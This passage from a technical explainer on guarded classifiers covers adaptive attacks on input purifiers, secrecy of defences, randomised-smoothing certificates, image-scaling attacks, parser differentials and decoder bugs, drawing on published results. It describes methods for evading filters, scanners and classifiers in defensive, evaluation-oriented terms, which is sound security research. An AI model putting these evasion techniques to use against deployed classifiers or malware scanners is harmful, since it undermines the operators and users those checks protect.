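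PurSAMERE fixes its random values, so it doesn't rely on randomness for protection. Its robust accuracy under this attack is 69.1%, far above the previous best of 39.2%. However, Hoang and colleagues computed gradients only with the simplest BPDA stand-in, which treats the guard as if it returned its input unchanged. DiffPure's robust accuracy was almost 35 points higher under BPDA than under PGD with averaging. BPDA could be similarly weak against PurSAMERE, so 69.1% may not be a lower bound. Hoang and colleagues also trained the classifier on the guard's outputs, so the result is little evidence of how well PurSAMERE would protect a classifier that somebody else trained.

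### Examples that need the guard

A recording designed to fool the guard and classifier together may not fool the classifier alone. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* tested this in 2026 with a system that checks whether two recordings come from the same speaker. The attacker used 50 steps of iterative FGSM, computing gradients through the whole guarded system. The experimenters then removed the guard and tried the resulting recordings on the classifier alone.

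The table shows equal error rates in percent, and a higher rate means a more successful attack. Without an attack or guard, the rate was 1.25%. PnP is the paper's own guard, a network trained to add noise fitted to each recording. PnP-Gaussian adds this noise directly, while PnP-Diff mixes it in using the diffusion formula.

| Guard | Unaware attack | Aware attack | Aware attack, guard removed |
|---|---|---|---|
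| None | 69.35 | – | – |
| Random noise | 3.80 | 41.60 | 2.40 |
| AudioPure | 3.85 | 10.40 | 8.60 |
| PnP-Gaussian | 6.70 | 53.30 | 1.20 |
| PnP-Diff, one step | 4.45 | 11.15 | 14.60 |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 4.10 | 9.35 | 2.70 |

For PnP-Gaussian, the attacked recordings caused an error rate of 53.30% with the guard and only 1.20% without it, about the same as recordings nobody had attacked. The attacker had found changes that had little effect on the recogniser unless the guard processed them first. Random noise shows almost the same pattern.

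The pattern has exceptions. Examples made against one-step PnP-Diff worked slightly better without the guard, and those made against AudioPure lost little of their effect. These alterations seem to exploit the recogniser itself and pass through the guard largely intact.

A stored collection of adversarial examples is therefore a poor test for any system other than the one it was made for. If a team runs examples from an old guarded system on a new one, a high score may mean only that the examples were tailored to the old system. For the same reason, the team can't rule out that a suspicious recording is adversarial by checking that the recogniser gives the right answer without the guard.

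An operator could also flag recordings whose scores change when the guard is switched on, much as Kayhan and Yan's gate does. The speaker-verification paper tested this on examples made against the recogniser alone. With the threshold set to flag 1% of genuine recordings, PnP-Diff caught 96.60% of the attacked ones. But an attacker who knew about this check could look for a recording that scores similarly with and without the guard, and the paper did not test detection against such an attacker.

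An unaware test can also lead to the wrong conclusion about a guard's design. Under the unaware attack, AudioPure's noise and denoiser together did no better than noise alone, and the paper concludes that most of the protection comes from the noise. Under the aware attack, however, the error rate was 41.60% for noise alone and 10.40% for AudioPure. The denoiser may really protect against aware attackers, or it may just make the gradient harder to follow. The description of the aware attack doesn't mention averaging over random draws, so a stronger attack might narrow the gap.

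### What a secret guard hides

An attacker benefits from knowing what the system contains, because an alteration may have to work against the whole system. The defender can keep secret the guard's existence, the kind of transformation it uses, its settings or weights, and any key or random values. Some of these are harder to discover than others.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied the simplest thing a defender can keep secret, whether a model has any defence at all. They used nine attacks and 181 image classifiers. The attacker computed each image alteration on a substitute model and then tried it on the target. Attacks worked best when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended.

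On CIFAR-10, attacks on undefended targets lowered accuracy by an average of 49.2 points more when the substitute was also undefended. Against defended targets, using a defended substitute lowered accuracy by only 4.6 points more on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on ImageNet. Disclosing that a model is well defended therefore helps attackers fairly little. The study covered several types of defence, including adversarial training, so the figures may differ for guards alone.

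Fenaux and colleagues also treat disclosure as a game. The attacker can match a defence that the defender announces, but has to guess at a secret one and will sometimes guess wrong. They conclude that concealing a defence can improve security, particularly if the defender varies it.

### Working out the guard from labels

An attacker can sometimes discover a secret transformation by querying the system. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* measured how much attackers gain by doing so. The target was a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, with different preprocessing steps in front of it. The attacker saw only the output labels and tried to make the model output a wrong one with the smallest Euclidean change to the picture. The table shows the average size of that change, so higher numbers are better for the defender.

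| Step before the classifier | Unaware attack | Aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resizing from 1,024 to 224, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resizing from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| SwinIR, a learned denoiser | 24.4 | 10.5 |
| Eight learned compressors | 24.0–32.7 | 6.6–15.8 |

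Nearest-pixel resizing makes an attack look more than four times weaker when the attacker doesn't know about the step, but this protection disappears almost completely when the attacker does. Resizing from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 keeps about one pixel in 21. An unaware attacker spreads the change over all the original pixels, which multiplies its Euclidean length by about √21, or 4.6. Multiplying 3.6 by 4.6 gives about 16.5, which matches the measured figure. An attacker who knows which pixels are kept changes only those.

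The attacker who knew about the guard needed a smaller change with rounding and JPEG compression than with no preprocessing. This fits the cat example, where an attacker who knows the rounding boundaries can use the guard to enlarge small changes.

Learned preprocessors kept more of their effect. Against them, aware attackers needed changes about two to four times as large as against the bare classifier. Some of this may be real protection, but some may be due to the limits of the attack, which assumes that applying a step twice has the same effect as applying it once. That is true of resizing and rounding but not of the learned steps. An earlier aware attack needed a change of 55.0 against the SwinIR denoiser, more than five times the 10.5 in the table, so testing with only that attack would have greatly overstated the denoiser's protection.

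An attacker has to identify the preprocessing step before using an attack that accounts for it. Sitawarin and colleagues worked through a list of candidate steps, checking whether the model's labels matched what they would expect if each guess were right. They tried this on public models whose real preprocessing they could look up. Identifying a typical resize took about 49 queries on average. If the attacker allowed for any size from 200 to 800 pixels, the average rose to 632 queries, and the number varied widely. Identifying the level of JPEG compression took about 70 queries.

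These numbers are small for an attacker who is already sending queries. In the paper's experiments, the attacks kept improving until about 10,000 queries per picture, so 49 more add about half a percent, and the attacker has to identify the preprocessing step only once. However, the method can identify only preprocessing steps that are on the list. A learned guard with private weights would not be on it, although the attacker might try publicly available denoisers as substitutes.

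### Secrecy and Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long followed a rule, proposed by the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is a better secret than a system's design because there are too many possible keys to try, and the owner can replace one that leaks. Many people need to know the design, and it is hard to change.

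A hidden resize is a poor secret because it has few possible values. The typical resizes in *Preprocessors Matter!* cover seven sizes and two interpolation methods, for a total of 14 combinations, while a 128-bit encryption key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. An attacker can also get information about the resize from the labels the system returns, without stealing anything.

Gmail's file-type guard comes closer to Kerckhoffs's rule because its published design relies on a secret key. However, replacing a leaked key requires training a new network.

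A secret with many possible values can still fail to protect a system if the system's answers reveal it. Carlini recovered the secret input transformation of AI-Guardian, a defence published in 2023, and reduced the defence's robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%.

Operators still need not publish everything. Secrecy takes little effort, and it can stop attackers who have only one attempt or who don't want to risk sending many queries. Fenaux and colleagues also point out that white-box attacks are unrealistic against most real services, because companies guard their models' parameters closely. But it is a mistake to count this benefit as robustness. If a guard reaches 88% against an unaware attacker and 48% against an aware one, the 40-point difference depends on secrecy, and a single leak could eliminate it. Reporting both figures shows a buyer how much of the protection depends on secrecy.

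### Testing from the real input

Many tests alter the array of numbers that enters the classifier, but a real attacker usually controls only something earlier, such as the uploaded file. Tests that skip the processing in between can make a system look safer or weaker than it is.

The bilinear resize shows both errors. The best attack that starts from the full-size picture needs an average change of 6.0. Testing the classifier alone gives 3.6, which makes the system look weaker than it is. Testing from the full-size picture with an attack that ignores the resize gives 25.5, which makes the system look much stronger than it is. An evaluator needs to start from the real input and use an attack that accounts for the steps between that input and the classifier.

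Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so saving a picture can erase an attack's smallest changes. For example, adding 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 changes a value by only about a quarter of one step, which is lost to rounding when the file is saved. Sitawarin and colleagues note that earlier label-only attacks ignored this rounding. Evaluators can save and reload each altered picture to check that the attack still works.

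Other alterations exist only in the full-size picture, as in images that become a different picture when shrunk. The classifier may label the shrunken picture correctly, but that label is wrong for the picture the user uploaded. A test that starts after the resize cannot detect this attack.

Testing each step separately isn't enough either, because the results can't predict how well an attack will work against the steps combined. In another experiment, the attacker had to obtain one particular wrong label, which took an average change of 19.1 on the bare classifier. With only a crop, a resize or JPEG compression in front of the classifier, the best attacks that took the preprocessing into account needed between 19 and 30. With a resize, crop and JPEG compression in sequence, the attack that took them into account needed 153.7, and one that didn't needed 283.1. The combination may be harder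 to attack, or the attack may just work poorly against several steps at once.

The attack's settings also need to be tuned for each system. Good settings typically reduced the change to the input needed to fool the system by a factor of about 1.5, and in one case by a factor of 15. An evaluator who tunes an attack on the bare classifier and reuses those settings on the guarded system may therefore think the guard is effective when the attack is just badly tuned.

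## What can be proved about a guarded classifier

Tests give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, while certificates give a lower limit. A certificate is a proof that no change to a particular input, up to a stated size called the radius, alters the system's label. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the system labels correctly and certifies to at least a given radius. One well-studied design provides certificates for a system with a separate guard. The guard adds noise to the input and then removes it, and the system repeats this many times and takes a vote among the resulting labels.

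### Randomised smoothing

The proof comes from a method called randomised smoothing, which works without a guard if the classifier copes well with noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tight form of its guarantee. The system labels an input x as follows:

1. It makes many copies of x and adds fresh Gaussian noise of typical size σ to every pixel of each copy.
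2. It runs the classifier on every copy.
3. It returns the label with the most votes, or no label if the lead could be due to chance.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. No change to x with a Euclidean length below R can alter the winner, where

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32.

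The formula works because the noisy copies form a cloud around x, and if an attacker moves x a short way, the new cloud largely overlaps the old one. After a move of length r, the winner's probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), and the runner-up's is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). In the example, a move of 0.32 is 1.28 standard deviations, which brings both limits to 50%, so the winner stays ahead after any shorter move. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works or how the attacker searches, so it also covers white-box attackers.

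For the linear cat classifier, the certificate is exact. Noise of size 0.25 moves the score by about 0.5, so a picture that scores +1 keeps the label "cat" in 97.7% of noisy copies. The formula then gives R = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which is the picture's true distance from the boundary.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a deep network, so the system uses the votes to estimate a cautious lower bound. The number of copies therefore limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on pA at 99.9% confidence is 0.9993, and the radius is at most 3.2σ, or 0.80 for σ = 0.25. With 100 copies and the same σ, the radius is at most about 0.38.

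### Putting a denoiser in front

Noise with σ = 0.25 shifts a typical pixel by about 64 of 255 brightness steps, and most classifiers trained on clean photographs perform poorly on such noisy images. When Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed an ordinary ResNet-50 this way in *Denoised Smoothing*, it labelled only 12% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. Cohen and colleagues solved the problem by training the classifier on noisy images, but this doesn't help someone who can't retrain it.

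Salman and colleagues instead placed a denoiser D before the fixed classifier f, so that the system votes over f(D(x + noise)). The denoiser's task is easier than that of most guards because it only has to remove noise of a known type and strength, added by the defender, rather than whatever the attacker chose. DiffPure also adds and removes noise, but if it labels each picture after a single run, there is no vote on which to base a certificate.

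They first trained denoisers to reproduce the clean image, then trained them further so that the classifier would give the denoised image the same label as the clean one. The further training left strange artefacts in the pictures but raised certified accuracy. This training normally requires access to the classifier's internals, so for classifiers they treated as closed, they used other networks as stand-ins.

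The table shows ResNet-50's certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, with the best noise level for each radius.

| System | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 32 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoiser trained with stand-ins | 48 | 31 | 12 | 4 |
| Denoiser trained with the real classifier | 50 | 33 | 14 | 6 |
| Classifier trained on noisy images, no denoiser | 62 | 52 | 39 | 29 |

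The denoiser closed more than half of the gap to retraining at radius 0.5, but much less at larger radii. Access to the real classifier added only about 2 points here. It mattered more on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 56% with access and 45% without.

Salman and colleagues also tried the method on four public image-labelling services, from Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, which they could only query. They sent 100 noisy copies of each of 100 ImageNet pictures and treated the service's most confident label as its answer. On all four services, smoothing with either kind of denoiser certified more pictures than smoothing alone. With 100 copies, the certified radius could not exceed about 0.38 at their usual confidence level. Sending 1,000 copies to Azure gave better certificates but required ten times as many paid queries.

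### Diffusion models as denoisers

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a published diffusion model and trained nothing. The diffusion model has a setting for each noise level, so the same model works for every σ. On ImageNet, with a classifier that scores 88.6% on its own, the system certified 71.1% of pictures at radius 0.5, 14 points more than any earlier method. Its clean accuracy at the noise level used for this result was 82.8%. Larger radii need more noise, and clean accuracy fell to 60.0% at σ = 1.

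The diffusion model ran only once per noisy copy. The usual series of small steps adds fresh noise each time, and the model then fills in sharp details that may belong to a different object. A single step gives a blurrier picture that classifiers classify correctly more often. A multi-step method that adds no fresh noise did even better, raising one classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with σ = 1 from 50.8% to 54.0%, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy.

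Denoising in a single step still leaves errors. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) show that the denoised image equals the clean image plus a multiple of the error in the noise estimate. The multiple grows with the noise level, so the classifier receives images increasingly unlike those it was trained on. They therefore searched for noise that led to especially misleading denoised images and trained the classifier further on those images.

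The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. The middle three rows use the same smaller classifier, with or without further training.

| System | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, nothing retrained | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Smaller classifier, nothing retrained | 62 | 54 | 30 | 13 |
| Trained further on ordinary denoised images | 68 | 59 | 39 | 22 |
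| Trained further on misleading denoised images | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |
| LipNeXt, no guard | – | 22.4 | – | – |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 pictures, so a figure near 74% typically varies by about 4 points by chance. The lead over Carlini and colleagues' 71.1%, measured on 1,000 pictures, could easily be due to chance. The gains over the same classifier without further training are larger, at 10 points for radius 1.0 and 16 for radius 3.0. These gains come from changing the classifier, so they are unavailable to anyone who cannot change it.

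The last row comes from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which describes a classifier whose scores provably cannot change faster than its input does. Its certificates are certain and need no noisy copies. But even a version with two billion parameters, trained for radius 1.0, had a clean accuracy of only 41.0%. For ImageNet, then, smoothing with a guard certifies far more pictures but takes much more computation for each one.

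### What the certificate covers

A smoothing certificate applies to one input, one norm and one radius. Gaussian noise gives a guarantee only for Euclidean length, although researchers have used other noise distributions for other norms. A Euclidean radius of 0.5 also covers changes to all 150,528 numbers in a ResNet-50 input at once, but only if each changes by at most 0.5 ÷ √150,528 = 0.0013, or a third of a brightness step. Covering changes of up to 4/255 to every number would take a radius of about 6.1. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is therefore not comparable with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

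The certificate can also be wrong because it relies on sampling. Salman and colleagues accept a 0.1% chance per input that the stated radius is too large. The system must draw new noise for every request so that attackers can't know it in advance.

Certification takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processes 825 images per second on an A100, a data-centre processor, and uses 100,000 noisy copies of an image for each certificate. That comes to about two minutes per image, or two weeks for the 10,000 test images at one noise level. Predicting a label without certifying it takes far fewer copies.

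Recent methods reduce this computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and reports certification almost ten times faster. *RRISE* (2026) replaces thousands of runs of the classifier with one run of a second network, which is trained to predict the votes. It then adjusts those predictions to give a cautious lower bound.

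Many attacks lie outside the guarantee. Even turning one black pixel white in all three colours is a change of length 1.7. The proof holds for any classifier, even one with a backdoor, so it covers a backdoor trigger that is small enough. But a 2-by-2-pixel patch can have a length of up to 3.5, more than the largest radius in the table.

A certificate doesn't show that the label is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes attacks on smoothed classifiers that produce an input surrounded by a certified region where every point gets the attacker's label. If an attacker changes a picture enough, the system may return the wrong label with a valid certificate. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it is measured on clean test pictures whose true labels are known, but in a live service the true label is unknown.

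### Replacing the denoiser or the classifier

The theorem still applies if the denoiser or the classifier is replaced, because it holds for any pair, but the radius has to be recalculated because pA and pB depend on both components. Suppose σ is 0.25 and 99% of a picture's noisy copies get the winning label, which gives a radius of 0.58. If only 70% get that label from a new classifier, the radius falls to 0.13. The radius can fall even if the new classifier is more accurate on clean pictures.

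In Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the results depended on both the classifier and the denoiser. With the same diffusion model and σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 55.7% with one classifier and 63.0% with another. Training both classifiers further on denoised images raised these figures to 63.8% and 65.5%. Replacing the denoiser can reduce accuracy more than replacing the classifier. With σ = 0.5, the same classifier was right on 72.3% of the images cleaned by a standard diffusion model, but on only 16.2% of those cleaned by a model trained solely on noise of size 0.25.

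Operators therefore have to repeat the sampling after every replacement. A service that certifies each request as it arrives does this automatically, but the certified accuracy in its documentation goes out of date. A user of somebody else's image-labelling service may not know that the provider has changed the model. *RRISE*'s shortcut has the same limitation, because its second network learned to predict one system's votes at one noise level.

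The standard proof assumes the same noise for x and its altered copy. That assumption could fail if the guard adds more noise to suspicious images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the guarantee still holds when the noise level varies between inputs, provided the level is constant throughout each certified region.

LipNeXt's kind of certificate is easier to combine with a guard. Hu and colleagues use the rule that when one function feeds another, the two together can stretch a distance by at most the product of their separate maximum stretch factors. If a guard g never increases the distance between two inputs, the classifier's certificate at g(x) also holds for the guarded system at x, with the same radius. A mean filter can meet this condition, but rounding can't, because it enlarges some small changes. An operator could swap one guard that meets the condition for another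 and recompute the radius with a single run. However, the classifier must already have certificates, and a guard is most useful for a classifier that has none.

### Why guarding is no easier than robust classification

Suppose a guard g completely repairs a fixed classifier f, so that f(g(x′)) is the true label for every x′ within a distance ε of any clean input. Then the combined classifier h(x) = f(g(x)) is robust at ε, because robustness at ε means giving the true label throughout that region. Building such a guard is therefore at least as hard as building a robust classifier.

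The argument also works in reverse. Given a robust classifier h, a developer can store one clean picture per class that f labels correctly. The guard runs h on the input and passes f the stored picture for the class h predicts. For a handwritten 7 that h classifies correctly, f receives the stored 7 and outputs "7". The guarded system is then exactly as robust as h, but the guard has already classified the input before f runs.

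The argument also applies to a guard that only partly succeeds, because the robust accuracy of f(g(x)) is the robust accuracy of h. Readers can therefore compare the robust accuracy claimed for a guard directly with that of the best robust classifier at the same budget.

But guards can still be useful despite the equal difficulty. Others may already have done much of the work, as they had for Carlini and colleagues, who used an existing denoiser trained to generate images. The argument also doesn't apply to attackers who don't know about the guard.

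### Detectors and the factor of two

Tramèr proved that a detector robust at ε yields a classifier robust at ε/2, so letting a system refuse inputs makes the problem only slightly easier. He compares the result to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors, because two errors can't turn 000 into 111, but can correct only one, by majority vote.

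He also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if any point within ε/2 of it gets a different label. If it accepted a picture altered by at most ε and given a wrong label, every point within ε/2 of that picture would also have the wrong label, including the point halfway to the clean original. This is impossible because the halfway point is also within ε/2 of the original, where the classifier is right. However, the detector may also reject clean pictures close to a boundary.

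A smoothing certificate can do the detector's check without a search. Suppose Carlini and colleagues' system refused every picture with a certified radius below 0.5. By Tramèr's argument, and apart from sampling errors, the system would then either correctly label or refuse every altered version of 71.1% of ImageNet pictures, for changes of length up to 1.0. Without refusals, the system certifies 54.3% of pictures at that radius. The refusals would lower clean accuracy from 82.8% to 71.1%.

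The route from detector to classifier has no such shortcut, so the resulting classifier is impossibly slow. Tramèr argues that it still tells us something about real classifiers, because a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computation does. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, and the difficulty is with new ones. His construction needs no extra training data, only extra computation when labelling. He acknowledges that this evidence is not proof.

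The objection is stronger for certified systems, because unlimited computation could certify any robust classifier by checking every point within the radius. Even so, published certified results on CIFAR-10 fit the factor of two closely. One classifier had 39% certified accuracy at a maximum change of 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255. With those limits doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector had 32%.

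Both proofs require a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two inputs is never greater than the distance through a third. The usual measure for sticker attacks, the number of neighbouring pixels covered, doesn't satisfy it, so the factor of two may not hold for these attacks.

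## Weaknesses that the guard itself adds

The proofs about f(g(x)) treat the guard as a function that always returns its output immediately. In a running service, the guard is a program that opens strangers' files, takes time and sometimes crashes. It may also be a model that an attacker can fool.

Magika is a network that helps pick a scanner for each Gmail attachment. After Nasr and colleagues changed a few bytes in malicious files, Magika sent the files to the wrong scanner.

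### Pictures that change when they shrink

Software has to shrink large uploads to the classifier's input size, and some programs read only a small share of the original pixels when they do this. An attacker who alters just those pixels can make a picture that looks like a cat at full size and a dog once shrunk. The classifier then correctly labels the small picture "dog", so a more robust classifier wouldn't help.

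Quiring, Klein and colleagues, in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, trace the cause to two numbers. The scaling ratio β is the old side length divided by the new one. The kernel width σ is the number of neighbouring pixels, in each direction, that the software blends into one new pixel. The software moves β pixels along for each new pixel, so it skips some whenever β is larger than σ. In their example, a row of nine pixels shrinks with a kernel two pixels wide. One new pixel is the mean of the third and fourth old pixels, the next is a copy of the seventh, and the other six have no effect. For a whole picture with the same ratio in both directions,

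share of pixels read ≤ (σ/β)²

Shrinking a photograph's shorter side from 3,000 to 232 pixels gives a scaling ratio β of about 12.9. With a kernel width of 2, the software reads at most 2.4% of the photograph's pixels.

This effect is called aliasing in signal processing. Samples determine a signal only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. Below that rate, very different signals can have identical samples. The attacker alters isolated pixels at exactly the spacing of the samples. People hardly notice these pixels among the unaltered ones, but the shrunken picture consists almost entirely of them.

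The remedy is to widen the kernel in proportion to the ratio β, so that the software reads every pixel, and to give all pixels equal weight. Area scaling does this by averaging each block. Suppose β is 4 and every pixel in a 4 by 4 block has the value 0.2. An attacker who wants the new pixel to be 0.8 has to change only one pixel if the software copies a single pixel from the block, but has to turn 12 pixels white if it averages all 16, and that change is easy to see.

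Quiring and colleagues tested this with 600 ImageNet pictures, the VGG19 classifier and three image libraries. In the versions they examined, OpenCV and TensorFlow used fixed kernel widths for most methods, while Pillow widened the kernel for every method except nearest-pixel scaling. The attack nearly always produced the intended label. Among 36 people who looked at the full-size pictures, most missed the attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow at scaling ratios above 5. They always noticed those on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling. Attacks designed for area scaling always produced the intended label but were always visible.

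A service that can't change its scaling method can put a guard in front of the scaler. Quiring and colleagues built one that replaces the pixels the scaler uses, each with the median of nearby unused pixels. This restored the original label for at least 99.6% of the attack pictures and kept it for at least 98.9% of clean ones. A faster version, which copies a random nearby pixel instead, kept the label for only 89 to 98% of clean pictures, depending on the scaling method.

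In 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reported the same scaling effect in production AI systems.

### A scaling defence in front of a weak classifier

The median filter stops an attacker from hiding a whole second picture. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) instead tried hiding an ordinary adversarial change, which is much smaller. Their attacker saw only the labels from the target, a ResNet-50 behind OpenCV's bilinear scaling, which shrank pictures from 672 by 672 pixels to 224 by 224.

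The table shows the percentage of pictures for which two attack methods succeeded within 20,000 queries. The perturbation's Euclidean length, divided by the scaling ratio, could be at most 1.0.

| Target | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 53.0 | 51.6 |
| With scaling, attack not adapted | 60.0 | 54.7 |
| With scaling, attack adapted | 90.0 | 86.3 |
| With median filter and scaling, attack not adapted | 34.0 | 34.4 |
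| With median filter and scaling, attack adapted | 67.0 | 59.4 |

Against adapted attacks, scaling with the median filter is safer than scaling without it, but the system is still easier to attack than the classifier alone. An evaluator who used only the unadapted attacks would wrongly conclude that the filter makes the system safer than the classifier alone.

The filter fails here because an attacker can easily change a median by a small amount. Suppose nine neighbouring pixels have the values 0.40, 0.44, 0.47, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.66, so the median is 0.50. The attacker can raise the median to 0.51 by raising the middle value by 0.01, but would have to raise five pixels to 0.90 to bring the median to 0.90, as hiding a different picture might require.

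Gao and colleagues got past four of the five scaling defences they tried. Three of these were detectors that look for traces of a hidden picture, and they could not distinguish the attack's small changes from ordinary variation. The random filter withstood the attack because, averaged over its random choices, it gives all nearby pixels equal weight, as area scaling does, and so leaves no neglected pixels to exploit.

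These results seem to conflict with those of Sitawarin and colleagues because the two papers measure the change differently. Sitawarin and colleagues found that an attacker who knew about a nearest-pixel resize needed a change of 3.7, against 3.6 without the resize. The 3.7 is spread over a full-size picture with about 21 times as many pixels as the resized one. Dividing it by the scaling ratio of 4.6, as in the table, gives 0.8.

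The attacker also chooses the size of the upload. In a test on faces with a budget of 2.0, HopSkipJump succeeded on 18.3% of pictures when attacking the classifier alone. It succeeded on 86.2% of pictures 672 pixels wide when attacking through the scaler, and on all pictures 1,120 pixels wide. Limiting upload size therefore gives some protection. On a commercial image-labelling service from Tencent, taking the scaling into account raised the attack's success rate from 21.8% to 51.7%, with 3,000 queries per picture at a cost of $1.18.

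### Two readings of one file

In an image-scaling attack, a person sees one picture in a file and the classifier receives another. Two programs can also interpret the same file differently. Researchers in language-theoretic security, who treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language, call this a parser differential. A parser is the part of a program that turns raw bytes into something structured, such as a grid of pixels. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, defines the problem as components that "fail to interpret input equivalently".

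A well-known case on Android phones had the same layout as a guarded classifier. One program verified an app's installation file, and a second unpacked it. *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, by Ali and Smith, describes how the verifier misread large values in a length field as negative numbers, so it looked for the app's contents in the wrong place. An attacker could put harmless contents there and malicious contents where the unpacker looked.

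Image programs can also decode the same file differently. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) altered a portrait until OpenCV rendered it incorrectly and its face detector found no face. Google Photos still displayed the face clearly. The file was a valid JPEG, so it also passed a check that tried to open it with PIL, another image library. If a guard checks files with PIL and the classifier opens them with OpenCV, the guard may approve a different picture from the one the classifier labels.

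Let b be the uploaded file, r₁ the guard's decoder and r₂ the classifier's decoder. A guard that only checks the file examines r₁(b), but the system's label is f(r₂(b)), so the check is reliable only if both decoders produce the same pixels from b. If the guard instead passes on its own pixels, the label is f(g(r₁(b))), which doesn't depend on r₂, so a difference between the decoders can't affect it. This is why the classifier should receive the guard's output and never re-read the original file.

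The alternative is to prove that both decoders agree on every file. Ali and Smith note that for some classes of format, no general procedure can decide whether they agree. They add that each parser may look free of bugs on its own, so testing the guard and classifier separately may not reveal a disagreement.

Some designs follow the rule only partly. If the guard saves its output as a JPEG, the classifier has to decode it again, but it opens only files that the guard's own encoder wrote. A plain array of fixed size leaves the classifier even less to interpret. A detector that approves a file and forwards the original breaks the rule, although it could forward its decoded pixels instead. Text can change meaning after it passes the guard if the classifier's preprocessing normalises it again. For example, a guard that searches for the word "free" may miss it in full-width letters, which a later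 NFKC step converts to ordinary ones.

Malware scanning can't follow the rule, because the user needs the original file. In *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, Jana and Shmatikov exploited differences between how scanners and ordinary applications read files. Even simple, easily recognised viruses got past the scanners without changes to the malicious code. Jana and Shmatikov argue that file processing has become the weakest link in malware defence.

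A single program can make the same mistake. USENIX (2020), an association for computing systems research, gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. The protocol included two length values, and the software checked one but used the other.

### Bugs in the decoder

The rule makes the guard's decoder the first program to open every hostile file. Many decoders are written in C or C++, where a coding mistake can let a file overwrite memory that belongs to something else. Stevens and colleagues looked for such mistakes mainly by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered files and recording what goes wrong. They found seven bugs in OpenCV, scikit-learn (a machine learning library), Malheur (a malware-analysis tool) and an archive reader that Malheur uses. The worst could let an attacker run their own code. Others crashed the program, and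 an operator then had to restart the system by hand.

Stevens and colleagues suggest opening each image with PIL before OpenCV. Of 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, PIL rejected all but seven (0.22%). This check works well against accidental damage but poorly against an attacker, who can use one of the seven every time. PIL is also a decoder, so it may have bugs of its own.

The damage can extend beyond the attacker's own input. Malheur groups malware samples by behaviour and keeps the measurements for all samples together in memory. One corrupted archive could overwrite the measurements of other people's samples, so that Malheur puts those samples in the wrong group. Stevens and colleagues demonstrated this with a standard memory protection switched off, so a real attacker would first have had to bypass it.

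The main argument for running the guard in its own process, with no network access and no access to the classifier's memory, is that an attacker might take over the guard's decoder. With this isolation, the attacker can still send any pixels to the classifier, which amounts to removing the guard. But the attacker can't change the classifier's weights or read other users' inputs, provided that the guard's process handles one input at a time and starts afresh for the next. The classifier's process still has to check that it receives an array of the right size with values in the right range.

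Isolation needn't slow the service much. A 224 by 224 colour picture takes about 600 kilobytes at four bytes per number, and a computer can copy that between processes in well under a millisecond. Starting a new process for every picture takes longer, so an operator may prefer to keep a pool of processes running.

Operators also can't rely on public vulnerability lists to learn about such bugs. Three of the bugs received entries, all for crashes or code execution. Bugs that only caused wrong labels or groupings received none, and maintainers marked many of them as not worth fixing.

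### What a guard can reveal about other people's data

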